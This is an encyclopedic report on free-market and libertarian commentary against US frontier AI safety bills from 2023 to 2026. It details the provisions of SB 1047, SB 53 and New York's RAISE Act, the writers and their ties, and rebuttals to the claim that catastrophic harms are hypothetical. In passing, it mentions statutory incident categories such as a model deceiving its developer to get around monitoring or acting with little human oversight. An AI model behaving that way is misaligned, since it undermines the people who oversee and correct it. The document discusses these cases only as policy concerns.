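# Free-market columnists against frontier AI safety bills, 2023–2025

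## The bills, from the proposals of 2023 to the laws of 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, free-market and libertarian opinion writers in the United States argued against a series of bills that aimed to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their main target was SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in California in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August. While the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, Kohler wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) that no other state's work on AI had caused as much controversy. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In 2025 California and New York passed lighter laws with the same purpose, while Congress debated whether to stop states from enforcing such laws.

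The bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Such a model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train it by running huge quantities of text and other data through it to adjust these numbers. Because "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, lawmakers have mostly identified frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used in training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, which columnists usually call "open source", by publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The bills address catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic damage, with human extinction as the extreme case.

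### Three proposals in 2023

In September 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a federal AI law. Its main proposal was a licensing system. A company developing a sophisticated general-purpose model (their example was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best) would have to register with a new independent oversight body, test the model before release and report incidents. The body could also audit the company. The senators wanted people to be able to sue AI companies over harms, with no protection for the companies under Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress never enacted the framework.

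President Biden issued his executive order of 30 October 2023 without a vote in Congress. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government that they were training one, how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. It did not require them to get a licence or forbid them to release any model. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but by then legislators had used the 10^26 figure in state bills.

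Wiener made his first attempt, SB 294, between these two, in mid-September 2023, when the legislative session was nearly over. It was an intent bill, which states what the legislature means to enact later and is not binding. It outlined safety standards and disclosure rules for frontier models, and a public computing cluster for researchers. SB 1047, which Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, turned that outline into duties and penalties.

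### Which models SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) treated a model as a "covered model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power for that training cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The developer who did the fine-tuning took on the duties for the new model.

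In Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), a briefing for the law firm's clients, the lawyers trace the 10^26 figure to Biden's order. How high was it? A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. OpenAI never published these figures for GPT-4. Leaked ones, of about 280 billion parameters in use at a time and 13 trillion tokens, give

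6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25,

which is close to the 2.1 × 10^25 that the research group Epoch AI estimated. The threshold therefore stood at nearly five times GPT-4. Legislative staff put the gap wider. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing in June, they wrote that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the threshold. On either figure the bill applied to no model then known to exist. That would not have lasted: by September Gibson Dunn expected the next generation to cross the line.

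The two tests would also have diverged over time. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could reset the number of operations each year, but the dollar figure would change only with inflation. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price then halved, a developer could run 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million, so cheaper computing would have let larger models fall outside the bill. The committee's staff recognized this and noted that the legislature might one day have to lower the dollar figure itself.

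The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had deeper doubts about fine-tuning. A derivative model is a copy or modified version of an existing model, and the original developer kept some responsibility for derivatives until someone else's fine-tuning reached the threshold. But OpenAI had reported that its models' behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee's staff put at about 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. The committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across so many possible changes. The bill's final wording also appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for less than $10 million is neither a covered model nor a "covered model derivative". The gap may not have mattered much, since the bill also applied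 to harms that the original covered model had "materially enabled".

### What counted as critical harm

"Critical harm" was the bill's term for the disasters it aimed to prevent, and it took four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
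- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded deepfakes, bias, job losses, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The word "ordinary" was added late. Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that if a model pieced together obscure virology papers as an expert might, and someone used the result to release a bioweapon, the harm would still count even though every paper was public. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill.

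### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers. The developer also had to be capable of a full shutdown, halting the training and every copy of the model under its control, which critics called a "kill switch". It had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for the ability to cause critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer chose the tests. It then had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, and publish it, redacting only trade secrets, legally confidential information and details that could endanger the public. The state attorney general could ask for the full version.

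Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. If a covered model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, nobody could release it or use it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance.

The general standard was reasonable care, meaning the precautions the law expects of a careful party, which courts judge case by case. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. The bill made these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a company could fully follow a good protocol and still lose the case. This is ordinary in negligence law, and it meant that no developer could know in advance exactly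 how much precaution was enough.

Other duties would continue while the model was in use. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the report. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

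The whistleblower rules were broader than the rest of the bill. A developer of a covered model could not silence or punish an employee who took a well-founded warning to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The employee was protected even if the warning was about a model too small for the bill to cover, and even if the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees for this purpose.

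Companies that rented out computing power also had to identify any customer who bought enough to train a covered model, find out how the customer was paying and what it wanted the machines for, and be able to switch the machines off. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

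Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power behind the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the threshold. Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages, and developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers. Gibson Dunn noted that the text did not limit the bill to companies located in California or to models trained or offered there, and thought this left it open to constitutional challenge. The bill would not have applied where federal law pre-empted, or displaced, state law on the same subject.

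The last part called for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research that would be housed at the University of California if possible. The project depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

### How the text changed during 2024

The bill kept changing while people argued about it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a public record of the versions, lists two amended texts in June, one in July and two in August, on the 19th and the 22nd, and there were others in the spring.

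The February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), centered on a "positive safety determination" that was removed before the final vote. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, meaning the ability to make a critical harm significantly easier to cause. A developer who could exclude it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. A developer who could not was still free to train, but only with a safety protocol, a shutdown capability and other safeguards, and only if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Even this version, the harshest, did not require proof of safety before training, although a quick reader could easily think it did.

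The February text was broader in other ways. It had no $100 million test and covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it might have covered much cheaper models later as training methods improved. It also defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivatives in a person's possession, while the final text limited the duty to copies the developer controlled.

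By June the bill included the $100 million test. The largest revision followed in August. Calvin, whose group supported the bill, published an overview of the changes, which matches the text the legislature adopted two weeks later on the points in the table.

| | Introduced, February 2024 | Amendments of August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no cost test | $10 million minimum added for fine-tuned models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; for fine-tuning, at least 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million |
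| Standard | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or take on the full set of duties | "Reasonable assurance" becomes "reasonable care" | Reasonable care against unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division, with power to charge fees | Division dropped; supervisory board grows from five members to nine | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models; existing Government Operations Agency writes the rules |
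| False certification | Perjury | Perjury penalty dropped | Signed statement to the attorney general; no new crime |
| Civil penalties | For any violation | Only after harm or with an imminent threat | Same limit; up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent |
| Court orders | Only after harm or with an imminent threat; could include deleting the model | Ordinary California rules on injunctions; deletion no longer named | Injunctions available, with no harm condition in the text |

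The last two rows show that the attorney general lost less power than supporters sometimes implied. The February version limited injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) to cases of harm or imminent threat. The final text applied that limit to fines instead. The attorney general could no longer fine a company for a paperwork failure that had hurt nobody, but could still ask a judge to halt a release before anything went wrong, though Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury, which is a high bar.

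The bill still contained the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty in June 2024, but both were gone by September. Writers who attacked either provision in September were criticizing an outdated version of the bill.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first law on frontier AI safety. It has been in force since 1 January 2026.

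SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the cost test, but applies its main duties only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), such a company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. With each new frontier model, it must summarize its risk assessments and describe how involved outside evaluators were. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally. Smaller developers above the threshold must provide a much shorter report with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

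Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

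SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its CalCompute provision, but dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous ones. Before the final vote, lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law requires companies to write and follow their own safety frameworks, without setting a safety standard itself.

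New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version that passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature had agreed to changes. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the whole article.

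The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, its revenue threshold and its published frameworks, and drops the ban on deployment. New York is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; before the amendment, the limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike California, New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce this rule, and the developers will share its running costs. This is the closest either state has come to the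 registration that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, although the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and developers need not pass a safety test to file it.

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Columnists who wrote about the bill in the summer and autumn of 2025 were working from the June text, which still included the ban on deployment and the larger fines.

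## Who wrote against the bills, and where

A small group of writers produced much of the free-market commentary on these bills. Several worked at the R Street Institute or the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), two Washington think tanks, and also wrote columns or newsletters, so the same article often ran in two or three places.

Many others also opposed SB 1047, and the dispute never followed party lines. In August 2024, the Columbia Journalism Review listed Meta and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li among the critics, and quoted Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who said the bill rested on a "completely hypothetical science fiction scenario". Eight California Democrats in Congress had asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had called it more harmful than helpful. The columnists made many of the same arguments as these critics, including the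 comparison to science fiction.

### Against licensing and a federal agency, 2023

The series began before any state had a frontier bill, when the proposal under discussion was a federal regulator. At the end of May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, were among the many who signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 5 June, the Washington Examiner ran *Becoming ungovernable* (2023), a guest article first published on AEI's blog. The article explained the extinction argument without disputing it: humans dominate other species because of their brains, so they might be unable to control a machine with a better one.

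The author objected to the regulators, arguing that they could not foresee the possible outcomes, that guarding against every foreseeable one would cost too much, and that politicians who had to choose would prioritize the risks that mattered to their voters and funders. As an example, the author said COVID-19 lockdowns may have done as much harm as the disease. This is an argument against confident regulation of anything new, and it does not depend on how likely extinction is.

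Katherine Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, made the fullest case against a new agency. Mangu-Ward, editor in chief of the libertarian magazine Reason, wrote the article at the end of 2023 for the February 2024 issue. She criticized the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, a milder Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, and Biden's executive order. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses had suggested the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI regulator, and Altman had called the nuclear comparison "a great analogy".

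Mangu-Ward wrote that she had no idea whether AI would bring a four-hour workweek or turn everyone into gray goo, and that nobody else knew either. If the best-informed people in the industry disagreed this much, she saw no reason to expect politicians to do better. She also feared regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Advocates of regulation often start from the same uncertainty and conclude that someone should at least be testing the models, so her case depends more on her low opinion of government than on her uncertainty about AI.

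She had a sense of how many bills were coming. She cited a trade group's count that state legislators introduced 191 AI-related bills in 2023, up 440 percent from the year before, which implies about 35 in 2022.

Newsletters were blunter. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *Now Biden Wants to Regulate AI* reprinted part of an attack on the executive order by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. He asked readers to imagine that regulators had capped the speed of the first microprocessors because they feared machines that could do arithmetic faster than people, and he blamed "technology doomsayers" for the order's safety section. The comparison does not fit well because the order did not cap the size or capability of models. From the New World, another newsletter, opposed licensing, arguing that the law punishes people who use email for scams, not the makers of email.

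Steven Greenhut also started early, and he went on to write more columns on SB 1047 and its successors than anyone else in this report. He first wrote against AB 331, a 2023 California bill on how businesses use AI, which was unrelated to catastrophic risk. *Will California Outsmart AI?*, in The American Spectator, argued that the state's lawmakers overestimate their power to change the world and that regulators move too slowly to keep up with the technology. He made the same complaint about SB 1047 a year later. His opposition to that bill therefore did not begin with a view about catastrophic risk, and a stronger case for the risk might not have changed it.

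### The campaign against SB 1047

Dean Ball wrote against California's SB 1047 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, while the bill still had its original definition of a covered model. *California's Effort to Strangle AI* went through the text term by term, beginning with the clause on models of similar performance. Ball stated his assumption that open-source AI is a net benefit for both innovation and safety. The legislature later dropped the performance clause, so his criticism of it does not apply to the bill that reached Newsom.

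The R Street Institute's op-ed *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, published before the legislature's final vote, was less careful. It described a regime based on "requiring permission from the state at every turn", but no version of SB 1047 had a licensing system, and even the February text left developers to assess their own models.

Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at AEI, followed SB 1047 the longest. He first wrote about it in May 2024. AEI's *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California*, from the same period, counted 31 AI bills before the state legislature and reported that prediction markets had at times put SB 1047's chances of passing at about 50 percent. In August, Rinehart published a second piece based on about a dozen conversations with people campaigning for the bill. He concluded that they knew a great deal about AI safety and very little about law.

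Rinehart's main column, *California's High-Stakes AI Bill Lacks Legal Awareness*, appeared in the first week of September, just after the bill passed. It ran in Techne, his newsletter at The Dispatch, a center-right online magazine. He called the premise that these models pose a threat "highly contested", but spent most of the column on how courts and agencies might read the statute. He worked from the current text, noting that the cost test had replaced the performance clause. He also estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra had used about half of the threshold, which put the frontier closer to the threshold than a comparison with GPT-4 would suggest.

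Rinehart was less hostile to government involvement than the headline implies. The federal AI Safety Institute had just announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to new models before release, and he called this approach "far better than SB 1047". A few lines later, he doubted that closer ties between AI companies and the government were a good thing.

Greenhut's September column reached the most outlets. He wrote it for the Orange County Register, one of the Southern California News Group's papers. Reason ran it as *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI*, and his employer posted the newspaper version as *Lawmakers think they are smart enough to control AI*. He treated the danger as fiction from a *Terminator* film and the bill as legislative hubris. His best evidence, which Reason's version lacks, is a quotation from Jim Wood, a Democratic assemblymember. Before voting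 for the bill, Wood admitted that he knew very little about AI but said he would rather risk getting it wrong than do nothing.

Greenhut was less reliable on the bill's contents. He credited lawmakers with removing provisions that could expose companies to lawsuits by the attorney general, but the final text still allowed such lawsuits. His prediction of "another bureaucracy" was better supported, since the bill still created a supervisory board.

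The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's newsletter ran *Will California Kill AI?* while the bill was on Newsom's desk. The piece warned that AI companies would leave California and perhaps the country, and quoted Fei-Fei Li on the damage the bill would do to open-source and academic work. It also mocked the plan for a state-run computing cloud, but did not discuss catastrophic risk.

Unsigned editorials were split on SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times editorial board backed it in *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (22 August 2024). The board would have preferred a federal law but thought Congress unable or unwilling to pass one, and hoped a California statute would push Washington to set standards that could replace the state law. The Southern California News Group's editorial writers leaned against the bill. After the veto, Greenhut cited a point from one of their editorials, that the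 AI bills Newsom signed at least dealt with actual problems, not imaginary ones.

Greenhut welcomed Newsom's veto in *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, a column published in The American Spectator in early October. He called the effort to prevent a catastrophe "rather far-fetched", though he allowed that AI raises some reasonable concerns. The conservative columnist George Will wrote about AI regulation in the Washington Post the same month.

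The think tanks responded in different tones. The R Street Institute, in *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, expected the federal government to keep the lead on frontier models and hoped other states would not copy SB 1047. AEI's John Bailey wrote in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* (17 October 2024) that the veto could clear the way for more pragmatic safety policy, and he was glad the bill had made policymakers pay attention. Of the writers who welcomed the veto, he was the most open to safety rules of some kind.

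### From SB 53 to 2026

In 2025 the writers shifted their attention from one bill to the states as a group. An article in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, criticized California and New York for trying to regulate frontier models beyond their borders on the basis of "amorphous safety concerns". The R Street Institute posted the same article as *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*. The article counted more than 240 pending AI bills in four Democratic states, about a quarter of the national total. Because the count included bills on every AI topic, such as algorithmic bias, it doesn't show how many rules a frontier developer would face.

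A second article in City Journal criticized the AI safety movement itself. Its author argued that AI progress was gradually slowing, which later models have not supported, and cited Rinehart's estimate that complying with existing regulation costs businesses between $4 billion and $177 billion. As the author acknowledged, the laws then in force in California and Europe covered technology and data in general, so the estimate does not show what a law like SB 53 would cost. The author also wrote in their newsletter, From the New World, that one of Rinehart's largest figures, up to 1,140 hours of paperwork per business, was for a federal reporting rule.

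Greenhut wrote about SB 53 in his newspaper column that autumn, tracing such laws to a European model based on "fear of the unseen". The R Street Institute published a copy as *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*. In The American Spectator's *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*, he welcomed the governor's veto of AB 1064, a bill about children and AI, and called the earlier SB 1047 "a convoluted mess".

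By then, Greenhut mainly wanted Congress to take over AI regulation from the states. He argued for this in The American Spectator's *Finally an Intelligent Human Approach To AI* and in a later column, *California's AI Fight Has National Implications*, which said that developers would struggle to keep up with changing rules from 50 states. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* supported a federal bar on such laws. The foundation's magazine, Reason, kept up its opposition after the first frontier laws passed, publishing *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* on 24 June 2026.

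### The Wall Street Journal

The Wall Street Journal has the most influential conservative opinion pages in the country, but its record on these bills is the hardest to establish because most of those pages are behind a paywall. Other sites have reprinted parts of three columns, by Andy Kessler, Jason Riley and William Galston, but none of these passages mentions SB 1047, SB 53 or any other bill. They also do not show where the editorial board, Allysia Finley or Holman Jenkins stood. Jenkins is a board member who, according to Fox News, writes the paper's twice-weekly "Business World" column. Working at the Journal is not enough evidence to assign him or Finley a position on the bills.

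Kessler's column is about whether machines can think. National Review's blog post *AI* quotes it at length. The column probably dates from around the turn of 2024, since the post also quotes an article looking back on 2023. Kessler argued that computers win in worlds with fixed rules, such as chess, while human life has no such rules. He still expected AI to "outpace humans in many areas". His argument addresses claims about sentient machines and barely touches the harms in SB 1047, because a model could give someone instructions for a weapon without being sentient. National Review's blogger agreed with Kessler about thinking machines but was gloomy about jobs, and neither discussed legislation.

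Riley came closer to the subject in *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies*. In the opening, which the Manhattan Institute reprints, Riley dismisses AI as overhyped and relies on a modest economic forecast by Daron Acemoglu, whom Riley calls a Nobel laureate. Acemoglu won the prize in October 2024, so Riley was writing after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. The line under the headline rejects "draconian regulations", so the column is an argument against regulating AI out of fear. If Riley had a specific law in mind, it would be named in the part that only subscribers can read.

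Galston, a Brookings Institution scholar who served in the Clinton White House, is not a free-market columnist, and the Journal publishes him partly as a contrast to its other columnists. In *AI Doomsayer*, a reprint of his column of 26 August, Galston (2025) found the alarm of Eliezer Yudkowsky excessive. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was about to publish a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Galston objected that Yudkowsky wrote as if nobody else were working on the problem, when Google's researchers had just published a long assessment of it. But he also wrote that the dangers "can't be disregarded" and wanted government and business to seek a balance between innovation and caution, a position compatible with supporting a law such as SB 53.

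The table separates the pieces that opposed a measure from those that only opposed alarm.

| Writer and outlet | Date | Kind of piece | Measure opposed | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest author, Washington Examiner | June 2023 | Think-tank blog post, reprinted | Regulation against extinction risk | Set aside |
| Mangu-Ward, Reason | February 2024 issue | Article by the editor in chief | Licensing, a federal agency, Biden's order | Unknowable |
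| Kessler, in National Review's extracts from the Journal | About the turn of 2024 | Staff column | None in the extracts | Doubts that machines will think |
| Rinehart, The Dispatch | September 2024 | Newsletter by a think-tank fellow | SB 1047 | Contested; a federal matter if real |
| Greenhut, Orange County Register and Reason | September 2024 | Column by a think-tank employee | SB 1047 | Denied, as fiction |
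| Greenhut, The American Spectator | October 2024 | Column by a think-tank employee | SB 1047, after the veto | Denied, as far-fetched |
| Riley, the Journal | October 2024 or later | Staff column | None in the free opening | AI overhyped |
| City Journal | 2025 | Magazine article | California and New York frontier bills | Dismissed in a phrase |
| Galston, the Journal | August 2025 | Staff column | None in the reprint | Real, but exaggerated by some |
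| Greenhut, newspaper column posted by the R Street Institute | Autumn 2025 | Column by a think-tank employee | SB 53 | "Fear of the unseen" |

### The writers' ties

Greenhut is R Street's Western region director. In September 2024 he quoted a letter urging Newsom to veto SB 1047 and disclosed that R Street had signed it. In October he quoted the same letter in The American Spectator, but attributed it to "prominent tech groups" and did not mention that R Street had signed. The byline gave his R Street position, so an attentive reader could have guessed the connection, but the September disclosure was better. Rinehart's column identified him as an AEI fellow, and Riley is a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute.

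The writers also quoted one another. Greenhut relied on Rinehart and on Adam Thierer, an R Street colleague who thinks the law should regulate what people do with AI, not the models themselves. Mangu-Ward quoted Thierer too, and City Journal's writers drew on Rinehart and shared an article with R Street. The Register, Reason, R Street's site and The American Spectator all printed the statement that the harms in SB 1047 were "theoretical", and all four took it from one letter. Someone who read it in all four might have thought that several people had looked into the matter separately.

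These ties are a reason to check a claim, especially when a writer's employer has already taken a public position on the bill, but they do not make the claim false. Whether anyone had used an AI model to cause mass casualties by September 2024, for example, is a question of fact that does not depend on who signed the letter. A job at R Street also does not show that an employer paid for the opinion. People with free-market convictions look for work at free-market institutes, and Greenhut was making the same case against AB 331 before SB 1047 existed. The bylines also do not show who funds the institutes or whether any donor cared about the bill.

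Supporters of the bill had ties too. Nathan Calvin worked for one of its sponsors, though his overview of the August amendments matched the bill's text.

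## The argument that catastrophic harms are hypothetical

Greenhut repeatedly quoted NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, signed in August with seven other groups. Under a heading that called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical", the groups wrote that there were "no real-world examples" of anyone misusing an AI model to cause mass casualties, but that the damage to California's innovation economy was "all too real".

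None of the columnists set out the reasoning behind this in full. Pieced together from what they wrote, its best version runs like this:

1. Nobody has used an AI model to cause a disaster of the kind the bill describes.
2. Law should respond to harms that someone has demonstrated, because rules written for imagined harms tend to miss.
3. Legislators cannot foresee a harm without precedent, least of all from a technology they do not understand.
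4. So the bill has certain costs and no benefits that anyone can show.

The argument is respectable. People can accept it without believing that AI is safe, and it guards against a real abuse, because legislators could justify almost any rule if they were allowed to multiply any guessed probability by a million deaths.

### No such disaster had happened

The eight groups were right about the record, but the record was short. ChatGPT had been public for about 21 months. If disasters struck at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years would be e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3/T, so a clean record is good evidence only against rates higher than that. With T = 1.75 years, the limit is

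3 / 1.75 ≈ 1.7 disasters a year.

Such a short period without a disaster could not rule out an average rate of one mass-casualty event a year. There were other reasons to think the true rate was far lower, but the absence of disasters was only weak evidence for this.

The models that SB 1047 covered had no track record because, as far as anyone knew, none existed yet. The fear was that larger models would have abilities their predecessors lacked, and the predecessors' good behavior is weak evidence about that. Whether the danger is large or nil, there are no past catastrophes to count until the first one happens.

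Such harms had happened before. The Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the NotPetya malware of 2017 did damage that a White House assessment put at more than $10 billion, twenty times the bill's threshold for a cyberattack. But nobody had shown that an AI model would make such an attack much easier. That is a narrower doubt than the word "theoretical" implies, and researchers can test it without waiting for an attack.

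As further evidence, the groups quoted a summary of new academic research, according to which language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and so pose "no existential threat to humanity". This claim is relevant to whether a model might escape human control, but not to misuse, since a model that can't learn on its own can still give a malicious user information from its training data. SB 1047's definition of critical harm also included harms far less severe than human extinction.

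The groups also applied a looser standard to their own forecast. They objected that catastrophic harm from AI had no real-world examples, but neither did the damage they predicted SB 1047 would do to California's economy, since the bill had not taken effect.

### Whether law should wait for a demonstrated harm

After the veto, Greenhut wrote that regulation should focus on "demonstrable harmful effects rather than preemptive design rules". He took the principle from Thierer and didn't explain why it should apply when the first demonstrated harm might kill thousands of people.

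Dean Ball gave the best defense of waiting in 2025 on the podcast 80,000 Hours, shortly after five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan. He argued that government in a democracy is meant to react to the public's impulses. He also argued that early rules tend to stick and can lock in assumptions that the technology later outgrows. His example was continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills while in use. If developers achieve it by letting a model read far more text at once, the rules need not change much, but if the model rewrites its own weights as it works, the risks are quite different. A law that assumed the wrong design would be a bad law. Ball said that even 60 or 70 percent confidence in a picture of the future is too little to justify imposing it on everyone else.

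But Ball made an exception for the threat from quantum computing. No quantum computer had broken the encryption that protects the internet, yet he thought the US government was right to set standards for replacing it, because mathematicians know what such a machine could do and what would stop it. So for Ball a threat can justify action before it has hurt anybody, provided the threat and the remedy are well enough defined. He also named biosecurity and cybersecurity as areas for early action, though more diffuse ones. The first two harms on SB 1047's list fall in those fields, but he had in mind defenses such as disease surveillance, not duties on model developers.

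How long it is sensible to wait also depends on the harm. Legislators can write a deepfake law after the first deepfakes and lose fairly little, but the first engineered pandemic would be the catastrophe they wanted to prevent. In the California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, staff acknowledged critics' complaint that the evidence was too thin to justify regulation. They responded by citing the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which describes a dilemma in which early rules based on weak evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the groups wanted, but disagreed with them on this point. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

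A more modest demand for evidence is harder to answer. An article in Fortune (2024) argued that AI rules should address only "marginal risk", which it defined as a new class of risk that existing policy cannot handle. Internet worms were one such case, because they changed how the country thought about its dependence on computers. Under this test, advocates of a law must show that AI adds to the dangers governments already police. SB 1047's drafters had accepted part of that burden, first in their definition of a hazardous capability and later in the exclusion for readily available information. It was still unclear whether any model would meet those conditions, but the bill applied its strictest rules only if one did.

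### What legislators can foresee

Greenhut's favorite argument was that officials don't understand the technology they want to regulate. In his Reason column, he recalled testifying in another state about a bill on vaping devices, where lawmakers passed samples around and looked baffled by them. He asked how many California lawmakers understood AI. He wrote that regulators who grasped the technology as well as its designers would be "start-up billionaires living in Mountain View", not state workers in Orangevale. That last point would also count against aircraft inspection, since inspectors earn less than airline owners.

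SB 1047 named the outcomes to avoid and left the tests and safeguards to the developer, who knows the model best. A legislator doesn't need to know how a neural network works to decide that nobody should help a terrorist culture a pathogen. Lawmakers' ignorance of the technology would be a serious objection to a bill that specified how to build a safe model.

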